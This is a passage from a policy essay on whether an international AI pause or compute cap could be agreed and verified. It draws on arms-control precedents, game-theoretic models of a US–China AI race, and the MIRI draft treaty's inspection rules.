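The objection about uselessness applies to a good part of the list. Long-range missiles left nuclear-powered aircraft with little to do, and it is hard to think of a target that needs a 10-gigaton weapon. Maas concedes that in some cases decision-makers thought the technology was unworkable, too costly or redundant. In others they stopped because of political instability, infighting or diplomatic haggling. Maas finds that concern about risks, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure was the real reason in only "a few cases".

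Those few are the best precedents for a pause for safety. The others are still somewhat useful to a strategist, because politics partly determines a technology's cost and viability. A government that withdraws a subsidy or leaves the law unclear can make a technology look like a bad investment, and investors may then give it up even if they have no view on its dangers.

Maas also lists features that seem to have made it easier for states to hold back on their own:

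- The technology needed many years of work with an uncertain payoff and no profitable products along the way.
- A single institution controlled its development.
- The public disliked it.

AI clearly lacks the first, since developers sell each generation of models and use the income to build the next. It mostly lacks the second, because several companies in two rival countries lead the field. Public dislike is now more of an open question, given the polls in which majorities support a pause. Maas adds that AI lacks many of the features that helped states agree on joint bans. By Maas's account, then, AI is a harder case than most on the list.

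### Technologies that somebody wanted

The research group AI Impacts has tried to address the uselessness objection by looking for cases in which the incentive to pursue a technology was large. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger studied three, and its *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from them. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* roughly estimates the value of what people gave up.

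| Technology | Estimated value forgone | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (cooling the planet deliberately) | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed even small experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local protest, accidents, bans and costly safety rules |
| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives, for COVID-19 | Ethics boards, which get blamed for harm but rarely for delay |

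If these estimates are even roughly right, people do sometimes forgo enormous benefits. The biggest doubt, which AI Impacts acknowledges, is whether any particular actor could have captured those benefits. Pfizer would not have earned trillions by finishing its vaccine a month earlier, and most of the gain from cleaner air goes to people other than power station owners. An AI company faces a much more direct temptation because it can charge for its models. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* also reports that candidate cases were found by brainstorming, asking around and searching written work, so three striking cases are little evidence of how often such restraint occurs.

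The cases are more useful for showing how restraint works. Safety rules made American nuclear plants about ten times as expensive to build. Companies then built fewer plants and gained less experience, so costs did not fall as they normally do with a new technology. Opponents of geoengineering created a similar cycle by objecting that nobody had shown it to be safe while blocking the experiments that could have tested this. A limit on deploying AI might slow its development in the same way, but AI Impacts is very unsure about this, because a lab may be able to build a dangerous system without deploying much.

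The geoengineering taboo also depended on very few people. After the editor of a major climate journal broke it in 2006, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold within two years. This kind of taboo works best in a small field at an early stage, and AI hasn't been that kind of field for a long time.

Norms against nuclear power were mostly national. Italy banned it while France built many reactors, and anyone who wanted less nuclear waste in the world could count Italy's ban as a partial success. AI Impacts points out that AI may not allow partial successes, because a single powerful system could endanger everyone. About 70 percent of nuclear weapons programmes stopped short, but that record is less reassuring if every government has to hold back. If each government independently had a 70 percent chance of holding back, two governments would both do so 49 percent of the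 time, and five would all do so 17 percent of the time. Real governments' decisions are not independent, because they watch one another, and one state's restraint could either reassure its rivals or tempt them to pull ahead.

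## Why were some international control regimes created while others failed?

Success rates show how often governments have accepted sweeping limits on themselves, but not why they accepted or refused. Finding the causes requires studying a few cases closely enough to see what each government wanted and what it stood to lose. The American plan of 1946 is a good place to start because it is the closest precedent for the boldest AI proposals.

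### The Baruch Plan

At the start of 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and some of its senior officials were seriously considering giving them up. A State Department committee asked a group of experts, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, how to bring atomic energy under international control. The experts thought inspections alone would not be enough. They proposed a UN Atomic Development Authority that would own all the raw material for bombs, run the mines and refineries, and take over every activity with military uses. Countries could still operate civilian power stations under licence. The Authority would spread its plants around the world, so no country would gain a dangerous advantage if the scheme collapsed.

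President Truman then chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present a plan at the UN, largely because Congress and conservatives found him acceptable. Baruch made the experts' version tougher and friendlier to business, as Zaidi and Dafoe explain in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). These were the main terms:

- The Security Council veto would not apply to atomic matters.
- Punishment for violations would be swift and might include atomic attack.
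- Private companies would keep mining and refining, and the Authority would own or manage only the activities that threatened world security.
- The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would hand over its bombs only at the end.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied within days with a plan that put disarmament first. States would destroy all atomic weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect, each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Only the United States had bombs, so it alone would have given anything up at the start. Historians believe the Soviet government expected a refusal and made the offer mainly for propaganda.

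In December 1946, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, known as the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. According to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a forum post, negotiations continued until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

### Why the plan failed

Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan had several separate problems, and that fixing one or two would not have saved it.

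One reason the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy failed was the order of its steps. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, observed that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, which were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Baruch wanted the Soviets to give up both before the Americans decided whether to go ahead. Gromyko's counterproposal reversed the order, which only moved the risk to the United States. Inspections posed a similar problem, because any thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them what to bomb.

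Neither the Soviet nor the American leadership wanted an agreement very much. After August 1945, Stalin was fully committed to building a bomb, and he does not seem to have feared an arms race. Many American officials thought they needed the bomb to deter the much larger Soviet army, and expected to be the only ones with it for many years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. Two senior science officials had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, and the first Soviet test came about four years after the first American one. Officials who expect the much shorter American lead in AI to last could be making the same mistake.

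The policymaking was also muddled. Baruch spent much of the argument on the veto, which probably made little difference, because if a great power had broken the treaty, the others could have acted without the Security Council, and their only real sanction was war. But Baruch had told the public that the veto issue was vital, which left him little room to compromise. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that clearer thinking would have rescued the plan. They think it would have needed radically different circumstances to succeed, such as a Soviet Union content to be the junior power, or two rivals with equal nuclear and conventional forces.

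The last of these is mildly encouraging for AI. The United States and China both have capable developers, so a deal would not require one side to reveal everything while the other kept a monopoly. But they are far from equal in chips, and Wallace's objection would apply if an American government wanted China to open its data centres first.

Zaidi and Dafoe's most useful lesson for a strategist is that a radical proposal can become official policy very quickly. They say it helps if the technology is spectacularly disruptive and a crisis makes ordinary politics look inadequate. Both conditions were met in 1946, when the American government proposed international control of the bomb ten months after bombing Hiroshima.

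But much of this support was shallow. Baruch's team wanted a deal only if the United States made no substantial compromises, and by mid-1946 the administration was negotiating mainly for propaganda. A president's endorsement of an international AI agency would therefore make one more likely, but perhaps not by much. An additional offer to give up something valuable early on would be better evidence.

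Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this is a single case, and that historians know far less about the Soviet side. They also list ways AI differs. Private companies develop AI, whereas governments ran the early nuclear programmes. The bomb had destroyed two cities before the talks began, while the worst dangers of AI are still largely theoretical. More nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, but there is no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful to a state. Most of these differences make AI harder to control than the bomb was.

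### A weaker agency and an unequal treaty

President Eisenhower returned to the idea of an international atomic agency in December 1953, nine months after Stalin's death. The IAEA, which began work in 1957, was much more modest than the agency in the 1946 plan. It helped countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and inspected only the projects it assisted or that states volunteered. It did not own the world's uranium or forbid anyone to build a bomb. Neither superpower had to give up a weapon or open its military sites, so the two had much less to disagree about.

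The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 greatly expanded the inspectors' work. It let the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 keep their weapons. All other members promised never to acquire any and to accept inspections of all their nuclear material. In return, they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

Most countries had reasons to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, even though its bargain looks lopsided. Many could not have afforded a bomb, and others had a superpower's protection. Each also gained some assurance that its neighbours would not acquire nuclear weapons. The American and Soviet governments agreed on very little else at the time, but both wanted to stop other countries, including West Germany, from getting the bomb. India refused to join and called the treaty discriminatory. Dozens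 of states that share this resentment have since signed a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but Finke notes that no nuclear-armed state has signed it.

The history of nuclear control suggests that a weaker version of a proposal can succeed where the boldest one fails, and can later expand. The Baruch Plan failed, but Los Alamos National Laboratory counts nuclear safeguards as part of the plan's legacy. After inspectors discovered in 1991 that Iraq had hidden a nuclear weapons programme from them, member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency agreed on a model for wider inspections, 40 years after the agency began.

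An AI treaty modeled on the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty would let the United States and China keep developing frontier AI and forbid everyone else to start. This would be much easier to negotiate than a global pause, because the strongest states would give up nothing. But it would do little about the danger that worries supporters of a pause, since the most capable systems come from those two countries. A pause is more like the 1946 Baruch Plan, which would have restricted the strongest states too.

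### Ozone and germs

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 did make the leading producers give something up. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1985 British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Nobody had yet proved that CFCs caused it, but the prospect of more skin cancer frightened the public in rich countries.

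A handful of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs. DuPont, an American company, made about a quarter, but CFCs brought in only around 2 percent of its revenue, and it expected to be able to sell substitutes within a few years. In 1986 it came out in favour of international limits. The American Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would be worth far more to the United States than it cost, even if no other country took part. Governments rarely have such a good reason to act on an international problem regardless of what other countries do.

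The Montreal Protocol's negotiators also made it expensive to stay outside. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members and later to stop selling to them, so the market open to outsiders shrank as each country joined. From 1990 rich members paid for poorer ones to switch away from CFCs, and China and India joined soon afterwards. When emissions of one banned chemical rose again after 2012, scientists detected the rise in the atmosphere and traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

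Frontier AI shares some of these features. Few companies make the chips it needs, so a coalition that included the main suppliers could refuse to sell to outsiders. Scher and colleagues also suggest rewards for joining, such as security and access to AI infrastructure, with sanctions as a fallback. These measures might bring in smaller states but would do little to persuade the American or Chinese government to join. The economics are also quite different for the companies, because frontier models are the main business of OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business.

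States adopted the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 because they thought biological weapons were of little use. President Nixon had already ended the American programme in 1969. Germs act slowly and can spread to the attacker's own side, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies. The convention bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspections, because the Soviet Union would not accept them. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto.

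The Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them in an organisation that claimed to do civilian research. Some Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were cheating too. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992, under President Boris Yeltsin.

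The ban was easy to agree on partly because it had no inspections, which also made it easy to break. A compute cap without inspections might attract signatures in the same way, but it would probably be even harder to sustain, since few governments now dismiss AI's military value.

### A current case: autonomous weapons

For 13 years, governments have been discussing weapons that choose and attack targets without human control, under a UN convention on conventional weapons. In November 2026 they agreed to start developing rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that they have until 2028 and did not commit to making the rules binding. The UN Secretary-General had wanted formal negotiations to begin in 2026.

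According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), Russia would not let the final report use the word "negotiate", so the states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" instead. They could still turn that instrument into a binding protocol, but any member could later delay this.

The convention has 128 members and takes decisions by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed real negotiations, and campaigners say most states supported work towards a treaty. But even a majority could not outvote Russia, which, like the United States, wants to be free to develop such weapons.

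Supporters could leave the forum and write a treaty among themselves, as other governments did with landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. A similar one on autonomous weapons might still create some stigma, but it would not bind the states that matter most. Scher and colleagues avoid the consensus problem by proposing an executive council that starts with only the United States and China. This removes the potential vetoes of 126 other states, but the United States and China are the hardest to satisfy.

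### Conditions that recur

Five conditions come up repeatedly in these histories. It helps if few actors decide the outcome, they share a fear, they would lose little by giving up what the regime restricts, others can see violations, and a leading power is willing to spend money or give something up itself. The scores below are rough judgements.

| Case | Few decisive actors | Shared fear | Low cost | Visible violations | Leading power pays | Result |
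|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Yes | Partly | No | No | Only at the end | Not adopted |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Partly | Yes | For most members | Partly | Yes, with technology and protection | Adopted and mostly kept |
| Montreal Protocol | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Adopted and mostly kept |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Partly, by disarming first | Adopted, then badly broken |
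| Autonomous weapons | No | No | No | Mostly not | No | Still undecided |

In this table, states adopted a treaty when most of them had to give up little, and mostly complied when others had some way to detect violations. This makes sense because governments consider what they would have to give up when deciding whether to sign, and are tempted to cheat later.

Five cases can't prove a rule, though. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and the table covers at most five of them, so many theories would fit it equally well. The cases are also famous, so anyone who scores them already knows how they ended. A scorer could easily rate fear of germs as strong or weak, for example, depending on which suited the theory.

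Other cases fit the conditions less neatly. Dozens of countries have chemical industries that could make nerve gas, yet states agreed on a ban with inspections. Instruments around the world can detect nuclear explosions, and the great powers had carried out about 2,000 tests by the time they signed the comprehensive test ban in 1996. But the treaty has still not come into force, because 44 named states must all ratify it and several have refused. The conditions should therefore be used as a checklist rather than added up into a score.

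With that caution, they apply to the AI proposals roughly as follows.

| Condition | Global pause | Compute cap | International AI agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few decisive actors | Yes for now, but fewer chips may suffice later | Yes for now, with chip-making states if the cap covers supply | Few to found one, but nearly all states to give it a monopoly |
| Shared fear | Among many researchers, but not clearly among governments | The same, though a high cap needs less fear | The same, though an inspectorate needs less fear than a monopoly |
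| Low cost | No | Only if the ceiling is high | Fairly low for inspections alone, very high for a monopoly |
| Visible violations | Partly, since research is easier to hide than big data centres | Better than for a pause, if inspectors have access | Depends on the access states grant |
| Leading power pays | Not so far | Not so far | Not so far |

All three proposals benefit most from the small number of decisive actors, though that number may grow. The proposals differ most in how much these actors would have to give up, and the versions they could accept would also prevent less of the danger.

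Governments can also change some of these conditions. The Montreal Protocol used trade penalties to make staying out more expensive and payments to make joining cheaper. Allowing people to keep using existing AI models, as the MIRI researchers propose, would similarly reduce what countries give up by pausing. Shared fear is harder to create deliberately. Even the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki did not frighten the Soviet government enough to accept international control of atomic energy in 1946.

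### How agreements end

None of the eight treaties that Finke surveyed has criteria for ending once its aim has been met. This matters less for treaties on ozone or biological weapons, since hardly anyone wants to bring back CFCs or anthrax bombs. But most people who propose an AI pause want development to resume when it is safe, and governments may hesitate to sign if they can't tell when that would be.

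Several of the arms treaties let a country withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The United States used this clause to leave the ABM Treaty. North Korea used a similar one to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, although many members still do not recognise its departure. No state has withdrawn from the Biological Weapons Convention, but the Soviet Union violated it while still a member, so the length of a state's membership in a treaty can greatly overstate how long it complied.

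Finke considers several ways to decide when limits on AI could be relaxed, and each has a weakness:

- A fixed date is easy to verify but unrelated to whether AI has become safe. Companies could spend the waiting time preparing for a surge.
- A panel of experts could judge safety better, but governments may not want to defer to it.
- A period without serious AI accidents might seem reassuring, but accidents with weaker systems say little about stronger ones. Somebody who wanted to keep the limits could also cause an accident deliberately.
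- A joint international AI project could replace the race between companies, but setting one up might be harder than agreeing on the limits.

New START shows what can happen when a treaty's limits have an expiry date. The treaty capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each and was due to expire on 5 February 2026. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, but in 2025 President Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year. President Trump said this sounded "like a good idea", according to DW, but no negotiations followed. The treaty expired without an American response to the offer, as Liang reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026). Trump wanted a better agreement that included China, but China refused to take part.

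New START's expiration left the two largest nuclear arsenals without a cap for the first time in more than half a century (PBS, *Russia says it regrets expiration of last nuclear arms treaty*, 2026). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal under which neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they discussed a successor. After the six months ended, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'best' became the enemy of the good", 2026) described the two countries as still having no arms control between them.

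In November, Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, held their first three-way meeting in Shenzhen. They agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi, Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026). They also reaffirmed that nobody should ever fight a nuclear war, but Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting*, saw few tangible results from Trump's trip. China's presence is new and could eventually matter a great deal, but the dialogue is far from a treaty, and at the start of December there was still no binding limit.

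Finke recommends that an AI agreement end after five years unless the parties extend it. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. After extraordinary events, a member could leave on four months' notice, which is roughly how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. The expiry date might make governments more willing to sign, since they would not be committing indefinitely.

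If the limits had to be renewed, either the United States or China could end them by refusing to renew. The American and Russian governments had decades of practice with arms control and a cap on nuclear weapons already in place, and they still let the cap lapse. If the limits instead continued until both sides agreed to relax them, a government that wanted to escape would have to withdraw openly and take the blame. Such a treaty would probably last longer, but fewer governments would be willing to sign it.

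## When would rival states want an AI limit, and could they check that it is kept?

Whether the American and Chinese governments would accept an AI limit and keep renewing it depends largely on what each expects the other to do. Game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on other people's choices, can show when a government would want to hold back. How confident a government could be that its rival was also holding back depends on what inspectors can see.

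### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

In the prisoner's dilemma, the police question two suspects separately. Each suspect gets a shorter sentence by betraying the other, whatever the other does. So both betray, and both serve longer than if both had stayed silent. Many people think the AI race works the same way, because each country gains by rushing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither rushed.

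The stag hunt is a more hopeful model. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both wait for it, but either can catch a hare alone. Each hunter does best by doing what they expect the other to do. Both waiting and both leaving are stable outcomes, because neither hunter gains by switching alone.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argued in a 2026 essay that the AI race could be a stag hunt. In Carlsmith's example, a government believes that the risk of human extinction is 50 percent if it builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. Let extinction be worth 0, a world order led by its own country 1, and a shared order s. If the rival holds back, the government's two options are worth:

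racing: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

holding back: 0.9 × s

Holding back is better if 0.9s is greater than 0.5, or s is above about 0.56. It is therefore the better choice for a government that thinks a shared order is a little more than half as good as one it leads, even if that government is neither generous nor afraid of punishment.

If the rival races, the answer changes. Suppose that a world order led by the rival is worth 0.2, and that each country has an even chance of winning if both race. (These two numbers are invented.) The government's expected values are then:

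| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0.9s | 0.08 |
| **Race** | 0.50 | 0.29 |

Racing is now the best reply to a rival that races. If s is above about 0.56, the game is a stag hunt, and the government would hold back if its rival did. If s is between about 0.32 and 0.56, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The government would rather both sides held back than both raced, but it would still race against a rival that held back. Below about 0.32, the game is a deadlock, and the government would rather both sides raced than both stopped. Two officials who agree completely about the danger could therefore disagree about a treaty because one finds a shared order much harder to accept.

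Even in a stag hunt, holding back is the better choice for a government only if it is confident enough that its rival will hold back too. If s is 0.7, it must think the chance of that is more than about 62 percent. Carlsmith warns that pessimism can be self-fulfilling, because a government that assumes its rival will race has a reason to race, which gives the rival a reason to race too.

Carlsmith also considers that two hurried projects might be more dangerous than one. If both sides racing raised the risk of extinction to 90 percent, racing when the rival also races would be worth 0.06 in this example, less than the 0.08 from holding back. A government that believed this and whose s was above 0.56 would hold back whatever its rival did.

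### When one side thinks the danger is small

Now suppose that one government puts the risk of extinction at 1 percent, whoever builds superintelligence and however fast. If its rival holds back, racing is worth 0.99 to it and holding back too is worth 0.99s, so it will race unless it likes a shared order as much as its own. If it values a shared order 70 percent as much as its own (s = 0.7), it would still prefer mutual restraint (0.69) to a mutual race (0.59), so it might sign a treaty but would be tempted to cheat. If it also expected a 90 percent chance of winning the race, a mutual race would be worth 0.91, more than mutual restraint, and it would have no reason to sign.

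With s at 0.7 and a 10 percent risk under restraint, such a government would hold back voluntarily only if it believed that racing carried a risk of at least 37 percent. Most of the AI researchers in the 2023 survey put the chance of an outcome that bad below 10 percent. If racing carried a 10 percent risk and restraint cut it to 2 percent, s would have to exceed 0.92. The AI race could therefore be a stag hunt, but only if leaders are much more worried than most experts were in 2023, or nearly indifferent about who leads.

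Carlsmith points out that even states unconvinced that AI could cause human extinction could want limits, to stop a rival from trying to seize military supremacy or to reduce the risk of bioterrorism.

The public evidence about leaders' views is discouraging. GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) quotes President Trump as saying in July, "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period." Someone who believes that expects a large reward for winning, and the remark leaves out the risk, though leaders also talk this way to strengthen their bargaining position. A September column in Jewish World Review argues that Chinese officials already take the risks seriously, and that the difficulty is persuading them that AI safety is not a pretext for holding China back. If so, the Chinese government doubts American motives, and a treaty that bound both sides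 equally could partly address that doubt.

### Why inspections can prevent a deal

A government that wants mutual restraint still has to know whether its rival is cheating. Inspectors could check, but states rarely let them in, even though they would save a lot of money on weapons by doing so. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is because an inspector who can see whether a base holds banned weapons can also see how to attack it.

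They work this out in a model in which one state might secretly arm and the other tries to catch it. Leaving out a discount for future rewards, the first state keeps its promise if:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the other side can offer for compliance, G is the gain from success, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward that a state can expect to lose by cheating, since the other side will discover the arming once it succeeds and may discover it sooner.

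If λ is 0.1, S is 10 and k is 1, monitoring has to catch at least a third of attempts when success is worth 50, and about 89 percent when it is worth 100. G would be very large for a cheat who could gain a decisive lead in AI, so an AI limit would need very good monitoring.

The inspected state can safely allow only limited monitoring, because if the other side learns too much, it will gain more by exploiting that knowledge than by honouring the deal. An agreement is possible only if the least monitoring that deters cheating is no more than the most that the inspected state can safely allow. Coe and Vaynman call this tension the transparency–security trade-off. They show that without it, the two states in this model could always find a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

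Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but kept obstructing inspectors until the American invasion of 2003. The office that hid the weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had placed agents on inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. In captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether the inspectors' demands would endanger the regime. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had something to hide.

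Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could count them. They reached no such agreement on armies or aircraft. Factories could switch quickly from civilian to military planes, so checking a limit on aircraft would have required inspections, which British ministers feared would reveal how poorly defended Britain was.

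Cold War talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, when satellites could count the missiles. For the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American negotiators first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that they couldn't accept such inspections by the Soviets. They settled for access to one production plant, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile as it left without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

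The cases fit the theory well, and the arms races in them account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. But Coe and Vaynman chose the cases and judged how severe the trade-off was in each, so other explanations remain possible. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, shows that governments also seek such agreements to gain an advantage, and may reject a treaty because it offers none. Coe and Vaynman also assume that conflict or an arms race wastes resources that both sides could share. A government that expects to win the AI race completely, using few resources, might see very little to share, and then better inspections would not produce a deal.

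### The trade-off inside a data centre

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) extends the theory to technologies with both civilian and military uses. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) uses that work to place frontier AI between missile silos, which serve one purpose and are visible to satellites, and biological weapons, whose makers can use the same fermenters as a brewery. A large data centre is easy to see, but the same chips may serve a chatbot, a weapons laboratory and an intelligence agency. An inspector who checks whether a training run stayed under a limit could also learn how fast the country can mobilise computing power and how its best laboratory works.

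Daley thinks better technology could make this worse. The AI tools that help an inspector spot a forbidden training run also help the inspector infer other things from the same data, including data stored years earlier. The inspected state may respond by releasing less, which increases the other side's doubts and leads it to demand more. Daley proposes designing monitoring so that the inspected state can verify exactly what data leaves the building, but nobody yet knows whether such a system would work against a hostile government.

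How much checking is enough is also partly a political question. In 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Neither figure came from seismologists. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests. Negotiators on AI would have to decide how large an undetected training run they could accept, and opponents of a treaty could always insist that the checks catch smaller ones.

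### A test case: the MIRI draft

The 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues is a good test, because it specifies what each side would have to reveal. Besides banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP, it sets these rules:

- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would have to report each run in advance and get approval.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers would need no permission.
- Further training of models that already exist would have a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP, since people have already downloaded many powerful models and nobody can recall them.

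To enforce this, states would have 120 days to move every large group of AI chips into declared, monitored sites. A group counts as large if it has more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so a cheat who stayed under the size limit could run small experiments but would need years to break the ban.

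States would also forbid research that makes general AI cheaper to train, helps developers spread training across many small sites, or makes AI chips more efficient. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The draft estimates that the leading companies have around 5,000 technical staff.

Several of these provisions involve a severe trade-off. A developer would have to show officials all its training code and data for every run between the two thresholds, and inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve in writing. Carlsmith sees this as a major obstacle to any cooperative scheme that lets some development continue. An American company would assume that its methods reached Beijing immediately and could then be used in a secret Chinese project. Scher and colleagues offer lighter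 physical access at sensitive military sites, but a government would most plausibly hide such a project there.

A weakness in the inspection rules may matter even more. Inspecting a suspected undeclared site would require consensus on the agreement's executive council, whose first two members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. Each government could still use satellites and spies, and treat a refused inspection as a warning.

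If a state broke the rules, others would start with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they could sabotage its AI projects by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Members would promise not to regard a proportionate attack as aggression. Scher and colleagues cite strikes and sabotage against Iraq and Iran as precedents, but neither country had nuclear weapons. A strike on an American or Chinese data centre would risk nuclear war, so the threat is much more believable against small states than against the US and China, which matter most.

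Governments may also be slow to accuse a violator. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government tends to overlook violations to protect the process. Barnett, a co-author of the MIRI draft, replies in a later paper that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI would probably be worried enough to enforce the rules.

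### What inspectors could check now

Some of this monitoring needs only familiar methods, but other parts depend on technology that nobody has finished.

| Task | Tools that exist | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Find large data centres | Satellite images, power records, informers | A reliable way to find sites with fewer than about 1,000 chips |
| Track new chips | A few factories to watch, sales records | An international tracking system, and chips that securely report where they are |
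| Tell training from the running of finished models | Resident inspectors, limits on the cables between chips, switching chips off | Tamper-proof monitoring built into the chips |
| Enforce research limits | Interviews, whistleblowers, auditors | A dependable way to detect a small secret team |
| Protect the inspected state's secrets | Supervised visits, cameras, sensors at the perimeter | Proof that the monitoring reveals nothing else |

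Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find sites with 10,000 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. They cite an estimate that chip monitoring good enough to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop, with weaker versions available within months. Until then, inspectors would have to stay in the data centres permanently, or governments would have to switch the chips off and lose the income from them.

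AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues more confidently that inspectors could make unapproved training extremely hard to hide by working alongside staff, questioning them and examining the equipment. This is convincing for large runs at declared sites, where hundreds of employees would notice. It is much less convincing for undeclared sites or for research by a handful of people, and a treaty that had to last for decades would depend on catching both.

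### Why the chance may shrink with time

Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that monitoring gets harder with every year of delay. The threefold yearly gain from better algorithms is at the low end of the estimates, which run up to sixtyfold. A model that needs 10^24 FLOP to train today would take two years on 16 unmonitored chips. After two years of threefold gains, a cheat could train an equally capable model on the same chips in about 81 days, or in about five hours if the gains were sixtyfold.

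Carlsmith makes a similar calculation for a treaty already in force, using an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months. A secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. These efficiency gains would probably slow during a pause, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. Carlsmith therefore thinks that states could verify a pause of at least a few years, but doubts that one could hold for decades.

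Chips are also spreading through smuggling and ordinary sales. Most of the world's AI computing power is still in a few large data centres, but Barnett stresses that the absolute number of untracked chips is what matters, because a cheat needs only enough for one dangerous run. States that expect a ban may stockpile chips beforehand.

A dangerous model is harder to control once it has been trained. Training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run the result. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, so a government that deleted such a model could not prove that it had kept no copy. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models, partly because in August 2025 these did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research much. Companies are now racing to automate that research, so monitoring under a treaty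 might have to cover the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones.

Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and rates how far each could be undone:

| | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical changes, such as better algorithms or released models | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Political changes, such as company lobbying or states refusing inspections | 3 | 2 | 0 |

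These ratings are the judgement of one author, Barnett, who belongs to the team that wrote the MIRI draft. But the general pattern is plausible, because a government that refuses inspectors this year can admit them next year, while no one can undo the discovery of a more efficient algorithm. Barnett adds that there is no clear point of no return, so governments may recognise it only after passing it.

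### Could alarm arrive in time?

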